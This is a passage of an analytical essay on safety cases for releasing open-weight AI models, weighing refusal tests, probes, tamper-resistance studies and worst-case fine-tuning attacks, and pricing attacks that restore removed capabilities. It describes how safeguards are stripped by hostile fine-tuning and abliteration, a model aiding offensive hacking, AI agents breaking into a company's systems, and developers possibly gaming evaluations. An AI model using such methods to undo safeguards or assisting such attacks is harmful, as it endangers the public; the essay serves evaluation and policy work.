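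The third kind was a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) refers to "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. This sounds like the first stage of OpenAI's attack. If the company stopped there, the study missed whatever training on biology or hacking could add. The card reports scores for refusal and general ability but none for weapons or hacking, so an outsider can't estimate a margin.

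The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is plausible, since several of those models were generally stronger. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools and GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. Thinking Machines also recognised that matching other models' scores is not enough to rule out added risk, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility would make a harmful capability easier to use. For example, a model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment might help a novice more than a text-only model with the same biology score.

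Other developers and governments have used the period before release differently. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. UK and US government evaluators tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from taking part in offensive hacking. That finding shows how little the safeguards restrict use of the model's existing capability, but it doesn't measure how much further an attacker could raise that capability.

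### Could a later attacker do better?

An absolute claim holds only if the developer's attack is about as good as any later attack within the same budget. OpenAI's attack in 2025 plausibly met this condition, because the company used its most effective internal training methods, had datasets that a novice could not have assembled, and knew the model better than anyone else.

But the attack could have been stronger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their model also had only basic tools, although other research had found that splitting a task among several copies of a model can improve hacking performance.

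A later attacker will also have better tools. OpenAI used o3 to generate its faulty protocols, and someone repeating the exercise now could use a stronger model to write the training data. Better agent software might address the poor time management that held gpt-oss back at hacking. The same money will probably buy more computing too. The developer measures C(B) at release, but the safety case has to cover it for as long as people keep copies of the weights.

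METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model did not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own legitimate work and then publishes the improved weights. Someone who fine-tuned that version for harm would only have to do the last step of training, so a budget set for one attacker can fall far short of the total effort that goes into the final model.

A defender of the test can answer by adding a margin, as Buhl and colleagues proposed for hosted models. The developer would forecast the gain from future methods, g, and require

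C_measured(B) + g < H

Reviewers could then argue about the size of g, but only if the developer publishes H. A model close to o3's level in 2025 may have left room for only a small g in biology.

Another answer is that attackers with better tools will also have better open models to start from, so nobody will bother with the old one. This is probably true, but it replaces the absolute claim with a marginal one and depends on another company publishing the stronger model. If every developer reasons this way, each safety case depends on a future release that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

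Letting more people attack the model before publication would help. Thinking Machines suggests an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and revoke access. If vetted outsiders tried to raise the dangerous capability at this stage, the developer would learn whether its own attack was good while it could still withhold the weights. Developers could also repeat the attack every year, using current methods, on models they have already released. They could not recall those models, but the results would help them estimate g for the next release.

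Claims of tamper resistance have the same problem, as TAR's record shows.

### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

The argument for the marginal claim is that if people can already download a model with some capability, withholding another model with the same capability protects nobody and deprives users of its benefits. Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere.

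But each release changes what is accessible elsewhere. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and every developer treats an increase of up to 4 points as negligible. Six releases in a row could each add 4 points and pass, bringing the score to 64 without any developer reporting more than a negligible increase. Setting the threshold δ close to zero wouldn't prevent this, because the measurements are too noisy. Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several points wide on some tests, so real increases of that size could pass as noise.

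They acknowledge the danger and recommend judging absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases reaches the High level in small steps.

gpt-oss soon became part of the baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies publishing a 32-billion-parameter coding model by comparing it with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and the others solved 11, 10 and 7. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to raise risk meaningfully above what open models already posed. It left out malicious fine-tuning, on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

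Comparing a new model with an existing one without fine-tuning them can miss a real increase in capability. Two models that both solve 25% of the challenges as released might solve 30% and 45% after the same attack, and an attacker would choose the second. To support a marginal claim, a developer must either run the same attack on both models or use OpenAI's more cautious comparison, in which only the new model is fine-tuned.

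Open releases also help other developers build stronger models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 may therefore have added to the risk from open models partly through Inkling, and no test of Kimi K2.5 at its release could have measured that contribution.

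The baseline has risen a good deal since OpenAI's study. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was meaningfully below High for cybersecurity. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a commentary from mid-2026, calls open models extremely useful for orchestrating offensive hacking. It cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 performed competitively against closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer who promises to add nothing to the existing risk is therefore promising much less now than in 2025.

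One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If every developer in the example compared its model with the starting score of 40, the sixth would have to report an increase of 24 points. Tse and colleagues recommend a less strict remedy, which is to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They would also count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot restrict who uses it.

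The objection to a frozen baseline is that it would block harmless copies, since a second model that scores 64 adds little once the first is public. This seems right for the second model, but it doesn't justify the release that raised the best score from 60 to 64. The marginal argument is therefore much stronger for a developer who is following others than for one who is ahead. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored higher than the other open models, though it might not have if OpenAI had fine-tuned them too.

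As models improve, they will also start to fail the absolute test. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. A developer whose model fails has to withhold the weights or lower C(B) through filtering, unlearning or tamper resistance. It can then run the same attack on the model before and after the intervention to measure how much capability the intervention denied an attacker.

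## Why developers and evaluators may settle for weaker criteria

Few developers report running that attack. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports of most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since described a fine-tuning study of Inkling.

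Companies usually publish a list of what they tested, but they rarely explain why they left something out. Meta's explanation for not fine-tuning its coding model to be malicious is an exception. For most other releases, there is good evidence of what companies did but only circumstantial evidence of why.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can collect without claiming removal. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and hacking. Under the company's Open Safety Framework, "Limited" means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. This is the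 marginal claim from the previous section without a number for δ, the increase that counts as negligible.

The pretraining filters that Reflection AI describes took out duplicated text, sexual content and personal data. It plans filters aimed at individual harms for later models. Beam may therefore have read a great deal of virology, and the company's argument is that other open models know as much. It compared Beam with twelve of them:

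| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Beam's rank of 13 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 33% | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons | 31% | 61% | 1st | 61% |
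| Fragment Design | Splitting a DNA sequence into pieces for ordering and reassembly | None given | 82.1% | 11th | 100% |
| Screening Evasion | Disguising a DNA sequence from the checks on orders | None given | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% |

Beam did best on the knowledge test closest to biological weapons. Its lead means little, because the top five models scored within one point of each other and the test has only 100 questions, which gives a score of 61% a standard error of about 5 points. But a test this noisy also can't rule out that Beam adds a real gain of two or three points.

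Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

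The company acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several, but it still concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biology. That goes well beyond the data. If Beam helped one novice in ten write a good plan, a group of ten would still produce no good plans 35% of the time. Seeing none is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 26%. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't measure what either one adds. One of the ten Kimi users wrote a good plan, which gives little reassurance about the baseline.

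The Chinese company Z.ai has published less about GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. It published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article summarises an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

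For a model with public weights, the capability finding matters much more than the lack of refusals. The lack of refusals did make the capability easier to measure, but fine-tuning might still have raised the scores.

Other evaluators came to a similar view of GLM-5.2's abilities. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that a copy it ran itself solved three bounded tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan after the first approach failed.

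None of this work tests whether a capability is gone. That is reasonable where nobody has claimed removal, but it means the leading releases offer few examples of a developer putting such a claim through a hard test.

### What the rules leave to the developer

Governments have mostly required transparency about weapons and hacking risks rather than particular technical measures, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Nearly all published company frameworks set triggers for these two kinds of capability, which determine when the company has to act. But a company can set a trigger without deciding what evidence would show that its model falls below that trigger. Two developers with identical triggers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weights if only one of them fine-tuned the model before testing it.

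In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) wrote a public-domain template for a company framework based on the Code. The template has sections on adequate resources for evaluations, rigorous testing and independent outside assessors. Its risk assessment also has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", so comparison with an existing model is an expected part of the process, not something open-weight developers invented.

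*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) collects evidence for the same Code and grades models on it. Several of its benchmarks consist of harmful requests. CySecBench, for example, rates replies to requests for hacking help on a scale from refusal to a complete answer with working code. A model can do well on such a test because it lacks the ability to help or because it was trained to refuse, but only the lack of ability gives much protection when the weights are public.

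Elsewhere the rules for open models are looser still. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risk apparently doesn't cover them so far, and that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. In their Transformer opinion article, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel argue that release rests solely on the developer's judgment because no shared standard exists. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run such evaluations privately, but outsiders can't tell.

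### Why weaker tests are attractive

Developers have reason to avoid a strong test of removal because very little passes it. A company that promised to release a model's weights only after passing such a test would probably have to filter its data and train a new model, or give up on the release. It can meet weaker criteria based on refusal rates or comparisons with rivals.

Cost is harder to accept as an explanation for large companies. A serious search doesn't need to try every combination of attack settings, which Casper and colleagues note would take a prohibitive amount of computing even for one standard kind of fine-tuning attack. TamperBench used nine attacks with 40 sets of options each, or 360 runs per model. Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. One per cent of that, spread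 over 360 runs, would allow nearly 200 chip-hours per run, which should be plenty for short fine-tuning attacks, though not for a long campaign of reinforcement learning like OpenAI's.

Expertise and calendar time are probably the tighter limits. Few people can build the attack data, get training to work on a very large model and judge dangerous answers, and those people have other work. University groups often lack the computing power as well, which may be why so much of the evidence on removal comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

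Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it. The gap between their results and those of independent testers is well documented. This gap can arise without bad faith, because people who have designed a defence against one kind of attack naturally think of that kind when they test it. But they also have little reason to keep looking for stronger attacks once their results look good, since finding one would take weeks of work and make their paper less impressive.

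Benchmarks add to the problem when they give credit for low scores before any attack. Reflection AI compared how often the 13 models refused 398 high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while no other model refused more than 35.9%. Those differences matter to people who use the models as released, but they are almost no help in predicting how the models behave after abliteration. A developer can therefore rank higher without making its weights any safer once an attacker has them.

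Reflection AI also puts Beam's refusals at the top of its technical report. In the company's own Iris Safety Evaluations, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. During training, an automated judge rewarded the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the company describes the judge's setup as similar to the evaluation's. Reflection AI is open about this, and companies should train their models to behave as they want, but the result mostly shows that training produced the behaviour it rewarded. A failed probe has the same weakness when the developer has trained the model against probes.

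Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. If nobody tests models after fine-tuning, a developer gets as much credit for a superficial safeguard as for one that resists tampering, and the superficial one takes less work. Casper and colleagues describe this as a risk, not as something they observed a company doing.

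#### Access and time for outside evaluators

Before a release, outsiders can test only what the developer allows. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers audits with full access to the model one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. It calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open releases.

After release, evaluators can no longer cite lack of access as a reason for weaker tests, because anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune the weights. Yet CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resisted prompt-based jailbreaks, while noting that users who host the model themselves can circumvent those safeguards however robust they are. It found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. That finding is useful to a company choosing a hosted service, but it doesn't help estimate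 what an attacker could do with the weights.

One likely reason for using prompts is that they let evaluators compare models. CAISI compares Chinese open models with American models, many of them closed, and prompts work on both. An evaluator who wants one table for all models will tend to use tests that the least accessible model allows. Another likely reason is time. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, which is quick for a government body but was too late to affect the release.

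#### Competition

A new model's lead is short. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. If rivals catch up in about four months, two months of extra testing take up half of a model's time near the front, which gives even a careful company a reason to prefer the quicker test.

National rivalry also creates pressure for weaker criteria. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that Washington sees strategic value in advanced open-weight models. When GLM-5.2 appeared, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described political infighting and industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. Reflection AI, whose backers include Nvidia and Sequoia, tells prospective employees that the window for building open frontier models is closing and "this may be the last". A company that believes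 this will be reluctant to adopt a test that could delay it by a year.

But competition doesn't always stop developers from delaying a release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Warnings about open models can also serve commercial interests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

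These incentives give companies a reason to prefer a weaker test, but they don't establish why any particular company chose one. The company may sincerely believe that the model adds little risk, and sometimes it may have a good argument for its choice.

### Good reasons for asking less

A test that every model fails can't guide a decision. Enough fine-tuning can restore any capability, so if developers had to show that no amount of training would restore it, a thoroughly filtered model would fail along with one that merely refuses. This is a decisive objection to that requirement. It is a much weaker objection to measuring how much training it takes to restore the capability, since that amount can differ between two models even when both eventually regain it.

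Strong tests can also create hazards. A developer that fine-tunes its model for biological weapons has produced a file more dangerous than the one it plans to release, and must keep it from leaking. Detailed test materials can also be dangerous, so the company that designed the grading scheme for Reflection AI's influenza trial left out several key steps to keep the scheme from becoming a source of dangerous information. The trial used the 1918 virus because scientists have already reconstructed it and described the work. Both choices made the test less complete, but neither seems to have been made for convenience.

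Open weights have real benefits, which sometimes bear directly on safety. The UK AI Security Institute credits open models with more transparency, wider red-teaming and less concentrated markets. Reflection AI argues that open research is a better route to safety than secrecy. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

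This disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and the developer has to measure the risk however it is resolved. Suppose the benefits of a release would justify a 5% chance that novices can use the model to do serious harm, but not a 50% chance. The developer would still need a test that can distinguish the two. A refusal rate isn't evidence about what the weights contain, however large the benefits of release are.

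Developers do need less proof for weak models. In July 2026, the US and UK institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never executed arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models with their safeguards off did so on an average of 20 tasks. With a gap this wide, a developer could reasonably put less effort into testing whether attackers could fine-tune the model for hacking.

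The same model's results show why this has to be judged subject by subject. Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 open models on three of the six biology tests in the table above. All 13 beat the expert reference of 31% on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3%. Answering questions isn't the same as making a virus, but developers of current open models can no longer argue that their models are safe because they lack knowledge of the subject.

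### Telling proportion from convenience

Outsiders can check whether a company set its criterion before it knew the results, and whether the criterion matches the threat, even though they usually can't see the company's motives.

The order matters because a developer with several tests and no prior commitment can report whichever came out well. Suppose that a model still has a dangerous capability, and that each of four tests has a 30% chance of missing it. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gives a reassuring result is

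1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Real tests tend to miss the same things, which would lower the figure, but it would still be above 30% unless the tests always erred together. A developer can rule this out by publishing, before testing, which tests it will run and what result would stop the release, and then reporting the results of every test.

By this standard, OpenAI did fairly well with gpt-oss, since it says it set thresholds in advance, although outsiders can't check what they were. Reflection AI's definition of "Limited" is less strict because it depends on the terms "material" and "comparable" without giving a number for either. Beam led the pathogen test by 0.3 points, but the definition doesn't specify whether a 5-point lead would have been material, so the company could decide after seeing the score. Z.ai's two-week delay raises a similar doubt, because announcing a release date before the tests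 are finished suggests that the company didn't expect them to change its mind. Two weeks may still have been an honest estimate of how long the work would take.

Government evaluators generally do well on timing, because they run much the same tests on every model, but their tests may not match the threat. CAISI's jailbreak tests are suited to a user who sends prompts to someone else's server, but poorly suited to an attacker who has the weights.

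Reflection AI's influenza trial is harder to judge. The threat was a novice planning to make a virus, and the company tested novices on that task, which matches the threat better than any multiple-choice exam. However, the company says it gave them a pre-launch version of Beam and doesn't mention removing the model's refusals, while a real novice could download a copy with the refusals removed.

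## Which criterion the safety case should require

A developer can choose its criterion before testing by working out what the removal claim commits it to. The argument has five steps:

1. The claim concerns what someone who holds the weights can do.
2. That person can train the weights.
3. Tests that involve no training therefore cannot support the claim by themselves.
4. No finite set of attacks covers everything that person could try.
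5. The developer therefore has to show that restoring the capability costs more than a stated budget, with a margin for attacks that nobody has tried.

As before, C(B) is the highest score that any attack within budget B can reach, and H is the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. The requirement is then

C(m·B) < H

where m is the margin, a number greater than 1.

### Objections to the argument

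A safety case as a whole should be about harm, but the inability argument is only one part of it and should be about capability. A model that can explain virology leads to harm only if someone also gets the materials, does the laboratory work and escapes notice. Clymer and colleagues count an AI system as causing a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, so a developer could concede the capability and still have a case. A developer that relies on DNA suppliers to screen orders should say so in a separate premise and give evidence about the screening. That evidence might justify a higher H, but it has no bearing on what the model can do.

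Tests should include hostile fine-tuning because only one person has to succeed and share the result. Meta left it out of its tests, roughly because most people who download a model couldn't fine-tune it well. That objection is stronger for very large models, but a developer can account for this when it sets the budget, by assuming an attacker with few chips and testing what the attacker could do with them.

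Prompt-based tests are a poor guide to what hostile fine-tuning would do, which weakens the case for relying on tests without training. Che and colleagues found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well eleven attacks worked on 65 unlearned models, but the largest factor separated the two hostile fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Circuit-breaking and TAR held up about equally well against the best prompt-based attack, with biology scores of 28% and 29%, but scored 66% and 36% after the best attack on the activations or weights. The TAR model also struggled to write fluently. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that red teams for open models need access to the parameters.

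It is hard to dispute the premise that no finite set of attacks covers every possible attack. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, and prompts are only one means of attack. But every safety test has this limit, and Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, not exhaustive.

That standard is fair but harder to meet for public weights. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case over a deployment window and ask for a new assessment if the developer extends it. Deployment of public weights has no end date, so this year's testers have to be competitive with attackers several years from now. The margin is meant to cover the difference in capability between them.

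The most serious objection is that the requirement may be impossible to meet. If teaching the capability to a reference model never trained on it costs a few hundred dollars, removal alone cannot raise the cost of recovery to a million dollars. Tamper resistance might add something, but independent testers have usually found cheaper attacks.

I think the criterion is still useful even for the knowledge a developer most wants to remove, because failing it shows that removal cannot protect against an attacker with that budget. The developer then has to show that the model would still be too weak to be dangerous after relearning the material. The inequality allows for this because it limits the score after the attack, which can be low either because the knowledge is hard to restore or because the model can't do much with it.

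The size of the margin m is partly guesswork. Che and colleagues compare stress-testing a model to designing a building for several times its expected load, but AI developers have only a few broken defences to help them choose the margin. One of these, TAR, would have needed a margin of about 75.

### What each test can support

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Attacks covered | Cost | How to game it |
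|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe failure | The decoders tried cannot read the answers from the activations | Other decoders, knowledge that the activations don't express, speed of recovery | None directly | Hours on one chip, for a model of moderate size | Train against the same probes |
| Failed elicitation | These testers could not bring the capability out in the time they had | Better testers, later techniques, any training | Prompts, tools, steering, abliteration | Weeks of skilled work | Restrict access, or count refusals as inability |
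| Resistance to relearning | The tested facts are probably gone | Teaching the facts directly, skills that don't divide into facts | Fine-tuning on data without the tested facts | Short training runs, plus a never-trained reference | Choose unhelpful training text or a low learning rate |
| Tamper resistance | No attack tried reaches the threshold within the budget | Better attacks and better data | Fine-tuning on any data | Hundreds of training runs and a dangerous dataset | Report averages, stop early, rescale the weights |
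| Worst-case capability | The developer's strongest attack leaves the model below H | Later attackers, and whether any knowledge is gone | Anything the developer can do, including reinforcement learning and tools | A research team, specialist graders and a lot of computing | Attack half-heartedly, or choose H after seeing the score |

Che and colleagues' attacks on activations and weights needed less computation than the best automated searches for prompts, so training a model is not always the most demanding part of a tamper-resistance test. The test is demanding mainly because it requires running many attacks and preparing good data.

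The cheaper tests are good at refuting a removal claim and poor at establishing one. Che and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the difference. The best prompt-based attack raised the biology score by 10 points or more for one of their eight unlearning methods, while the best attack on the activations or weights did so for seven. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80% confident that the knowledge survived, and takes 1/8 and 7/8 as the chances that each kind of test would detect it. If neither test ever gives a false alarm, then after a test finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge survived is

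prompts: (0.8 × 7/8) / (0.8 × 7/8 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

tampering: (0.8 × 1/8) / (0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2) ≈ 33%

If prompts fail to elicit the knowledge, the reviewer should hardly change their mind about whether it was removed. Finding the knowledge with either test would show that it was not removed. The detection rates come from one benchmark and one base model, so the gap between the rates matters much more than their exact values.

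Models trained on filtered data have produced some false alarms, so a success should count against the released model only if the never-trained reference does clearly worse on the same test. It makes sense to run the tests that take the least work first and stop as soon as one reveals the capability. If none does, the developer still has to run the fine-tuning attacks. On these figures, one round would leave a one-in-three chance that the knowledge is still there.

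### Pricing the attack on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for about 17 hours on two H200 chips and report that the models withstood the attack. If so, a successful attack would take more than about 34 chip-hours.

Renting chips for the attack would cost between $78 and $234 at published rates. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists the company's own rate at $4.59 per chip-hour, or $2.29 for machines it can take back at any time, so the attack would cost $156 or $78. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved rates of $5.97 and $6.87, which bring the cost to $203 and $233. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the market rate on 28 November 2026 at $6.88, which brings it to $234. The calculations below use the $6.88 rate.

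One run may have cost even less than $234. Maiwald and colleagues believe the 17 hours covered all four fine-tuning runs, in which case each run took about 8.5 chip-hours and cost $58. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about nine hours.

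An attacker probably won't find the right settings on the first try. Forty runs, the number of settings TamperBench tried for each attack, would take up to 1,360 chip-hours and cost about $9,400.

The estimate depends mostly on the data, which could cost much more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. If it costs $50,000 and an engineer's time costs another $15,000 (both figures are assumptions), the whole attack comes to roughly $75,000. If published papers are good enough as data and the attacker does the work personally, the attack could cost a few hundred dollars.

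#### Larger models

For a fixed number of tokens, the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. The next table scales up the 34 chip-hours on that basis, using the sizes of Beam and Inkling for the last two rows. This assumes a larger model needs the same amount of text. Glarou and Jaggi found this roughly true of document filtering, but only for models of up to about a billion parameters.

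| Parameters | Chip-hours | Cost of one run | H200s needed to hold the training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 34 | $234 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 345 | $2,400 | 8 |
| 501 billion | 2,470 | $17,000 | 57 |
| 975 billion | 4,800 | $33,000 | 111 |

The last column assumes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a common figure for training all the weights, and 141 gigabytes per H200. Training a small set of added weights instead needs far fewer chips, about 14 for the largest model if the attacker stores its weights at 16 bits each. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory. If Maiwald and colleagues are right about the 17 hours, the costs fall to a quarter of those shown.

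Size therefore raises the skill required as well as the price. Jarvislabs says it rents out single chips without an approval process, and someone using one chip can follow a tutorial. Running a training job across dozens of chips takes experience that far fewer people have.

#### Who the cost would stop

The budgets in this table are illustrative, except for the last, which is the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

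| Attacker | Filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters | The same filter on a model with 975 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who cannot train models | Stopped until someone shares a modified copy | The same, and running the copy needs expensive hardware |
| Skilled individual with $5,000 | Stopped only if published papers are not good enough | Probably stopped, unless a much shorter attack works |
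| Small group with a biologist and $100,000 | Not stopped | Can afford one or two runs, but not a wide search |
| Well-funded group with $1 million | Not stopped | Not stopped |

On these figures, the cost would not stop a determined group from restoring what the filter removed from the smaller model. That model is still safe to publish because it is weak, and its developers say it isn't competitive with other open models of similar size. The developer of a frontier model would have to rely on the filter, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model that large.

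A small group could also cut its costs by choosing settings on a smaller model from the same family, then attacking the large one once. If the well-funded group shares its modified copy, the budgets in the other rows no longer matter. The developer should therefore base B on the best-equipped attacker who might publish a modified copy, not on the typical user.

Because rental prices change quickly, the attacker's budget B should be stated in chip-hours on named hardware, with a dollar conversion. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, the price of reserving one of AWS's eight-chip machines rose from $36.18 to $41.61 an hour, and AWS has since listed it at $54.92. A developer that had fixed B in dollars at the first price would now be assuming an attacker with a third less computing, even though the model was no safer.

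### Four positions on what to require

#### Tamper resistance with a stated budget

Some reviewers would accept a removal claim only if the model withstands hostile fine-tuning up to a stated budget. This requirement is most defensible when a capable model's danger comes mainly from facts that appear in few documents, and the developer filtered those documents out of the training data and so can explain why relearning the capability should be slow. Weapons-related biology best fits these conditions.

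However, the requirement may block most releases that depend on removal. The prices above suggest that even a good filter on a small model would fail against a group with $100,000, unless the attacked model was too weak to matter.

#### A worst-case capability test alone

The second position is OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, which requires no evidence of removal. I think this is clearly the best position for a model that stays far below H after a serious attack, since a removal claim would add work without improving safety. It suits small models, and also stronger models in subjects where they are clearly below H, as Kimi K3 seems to be at writing exploits.

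The position is weaker for a model that ends up just under H. A small improvement in attack methods could push it above H, and outsiders can't judge how close it is unless the developer publishes H.

#### Several layers, none sufficient

Casper and colleagues describe each of the safeguards they review as imperfect on its own but useful in combination. Their list includes filtering, tamper-resistant training, staged release, and tools for tracing where a modified model came from. If each of three layers stops 80% of attackers and the layers fail independently, then

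0.2³ = 0.8%

of attackers get through. But if the people who can defeat one layer can defeat them all, the figure is 20%. The evidence on open weights is closer to the second case, since one combined attack defeated every set of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Layers are most useful where the harm comes from many unskilled people, as with fraud or harassment, because stopping most of them prevents most of the damage. With weapons that could kill thousands, one success is enough to cause that harm. Clymer and colleagues recommend accepting lower probabilities for worse outcomes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does with its matrix of five levels of severity and five of likelihood. If no one has measured the combined effect of the layers, a developer can't use them to show which cell of such a matrix the release belongs in.

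#### Withholding the weights

If no available test supports the claim, the developer can keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues accept that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, but warn that keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power. Withholding is most defensible for a model that exceeds H in the worst-case test and whose dangerous skill is too close to ordinary ones to remove. The obvious example is a strong programming model that can find and exploit serious flaws.

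The usual objection to withholding full weights, that a rival will publish something similar anyway, is very weak for the leading developer. A developer that withholds them can still give partial access by offering supervised fine-tuning, or by publishing some layers and running the others on its own servers. Casper and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet understand how easily an attacker could reconstruct the withheld layers of a large model.

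#### Using the positions together

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a tamper-resistance test with realistic data and tools and a threshold of H is a worst-case test of a model after removal. A developer can start by running the worst-case attack on the unmodified model. If the score is well below H, it can release the model without claiming to have removed the capability. Otherwise, it can filter the dangerous material out of the training data or unlearn it, repeat the attack with that material included, and release the model if C(m·B) is below H. If the model still fails, the developer should withhold it.

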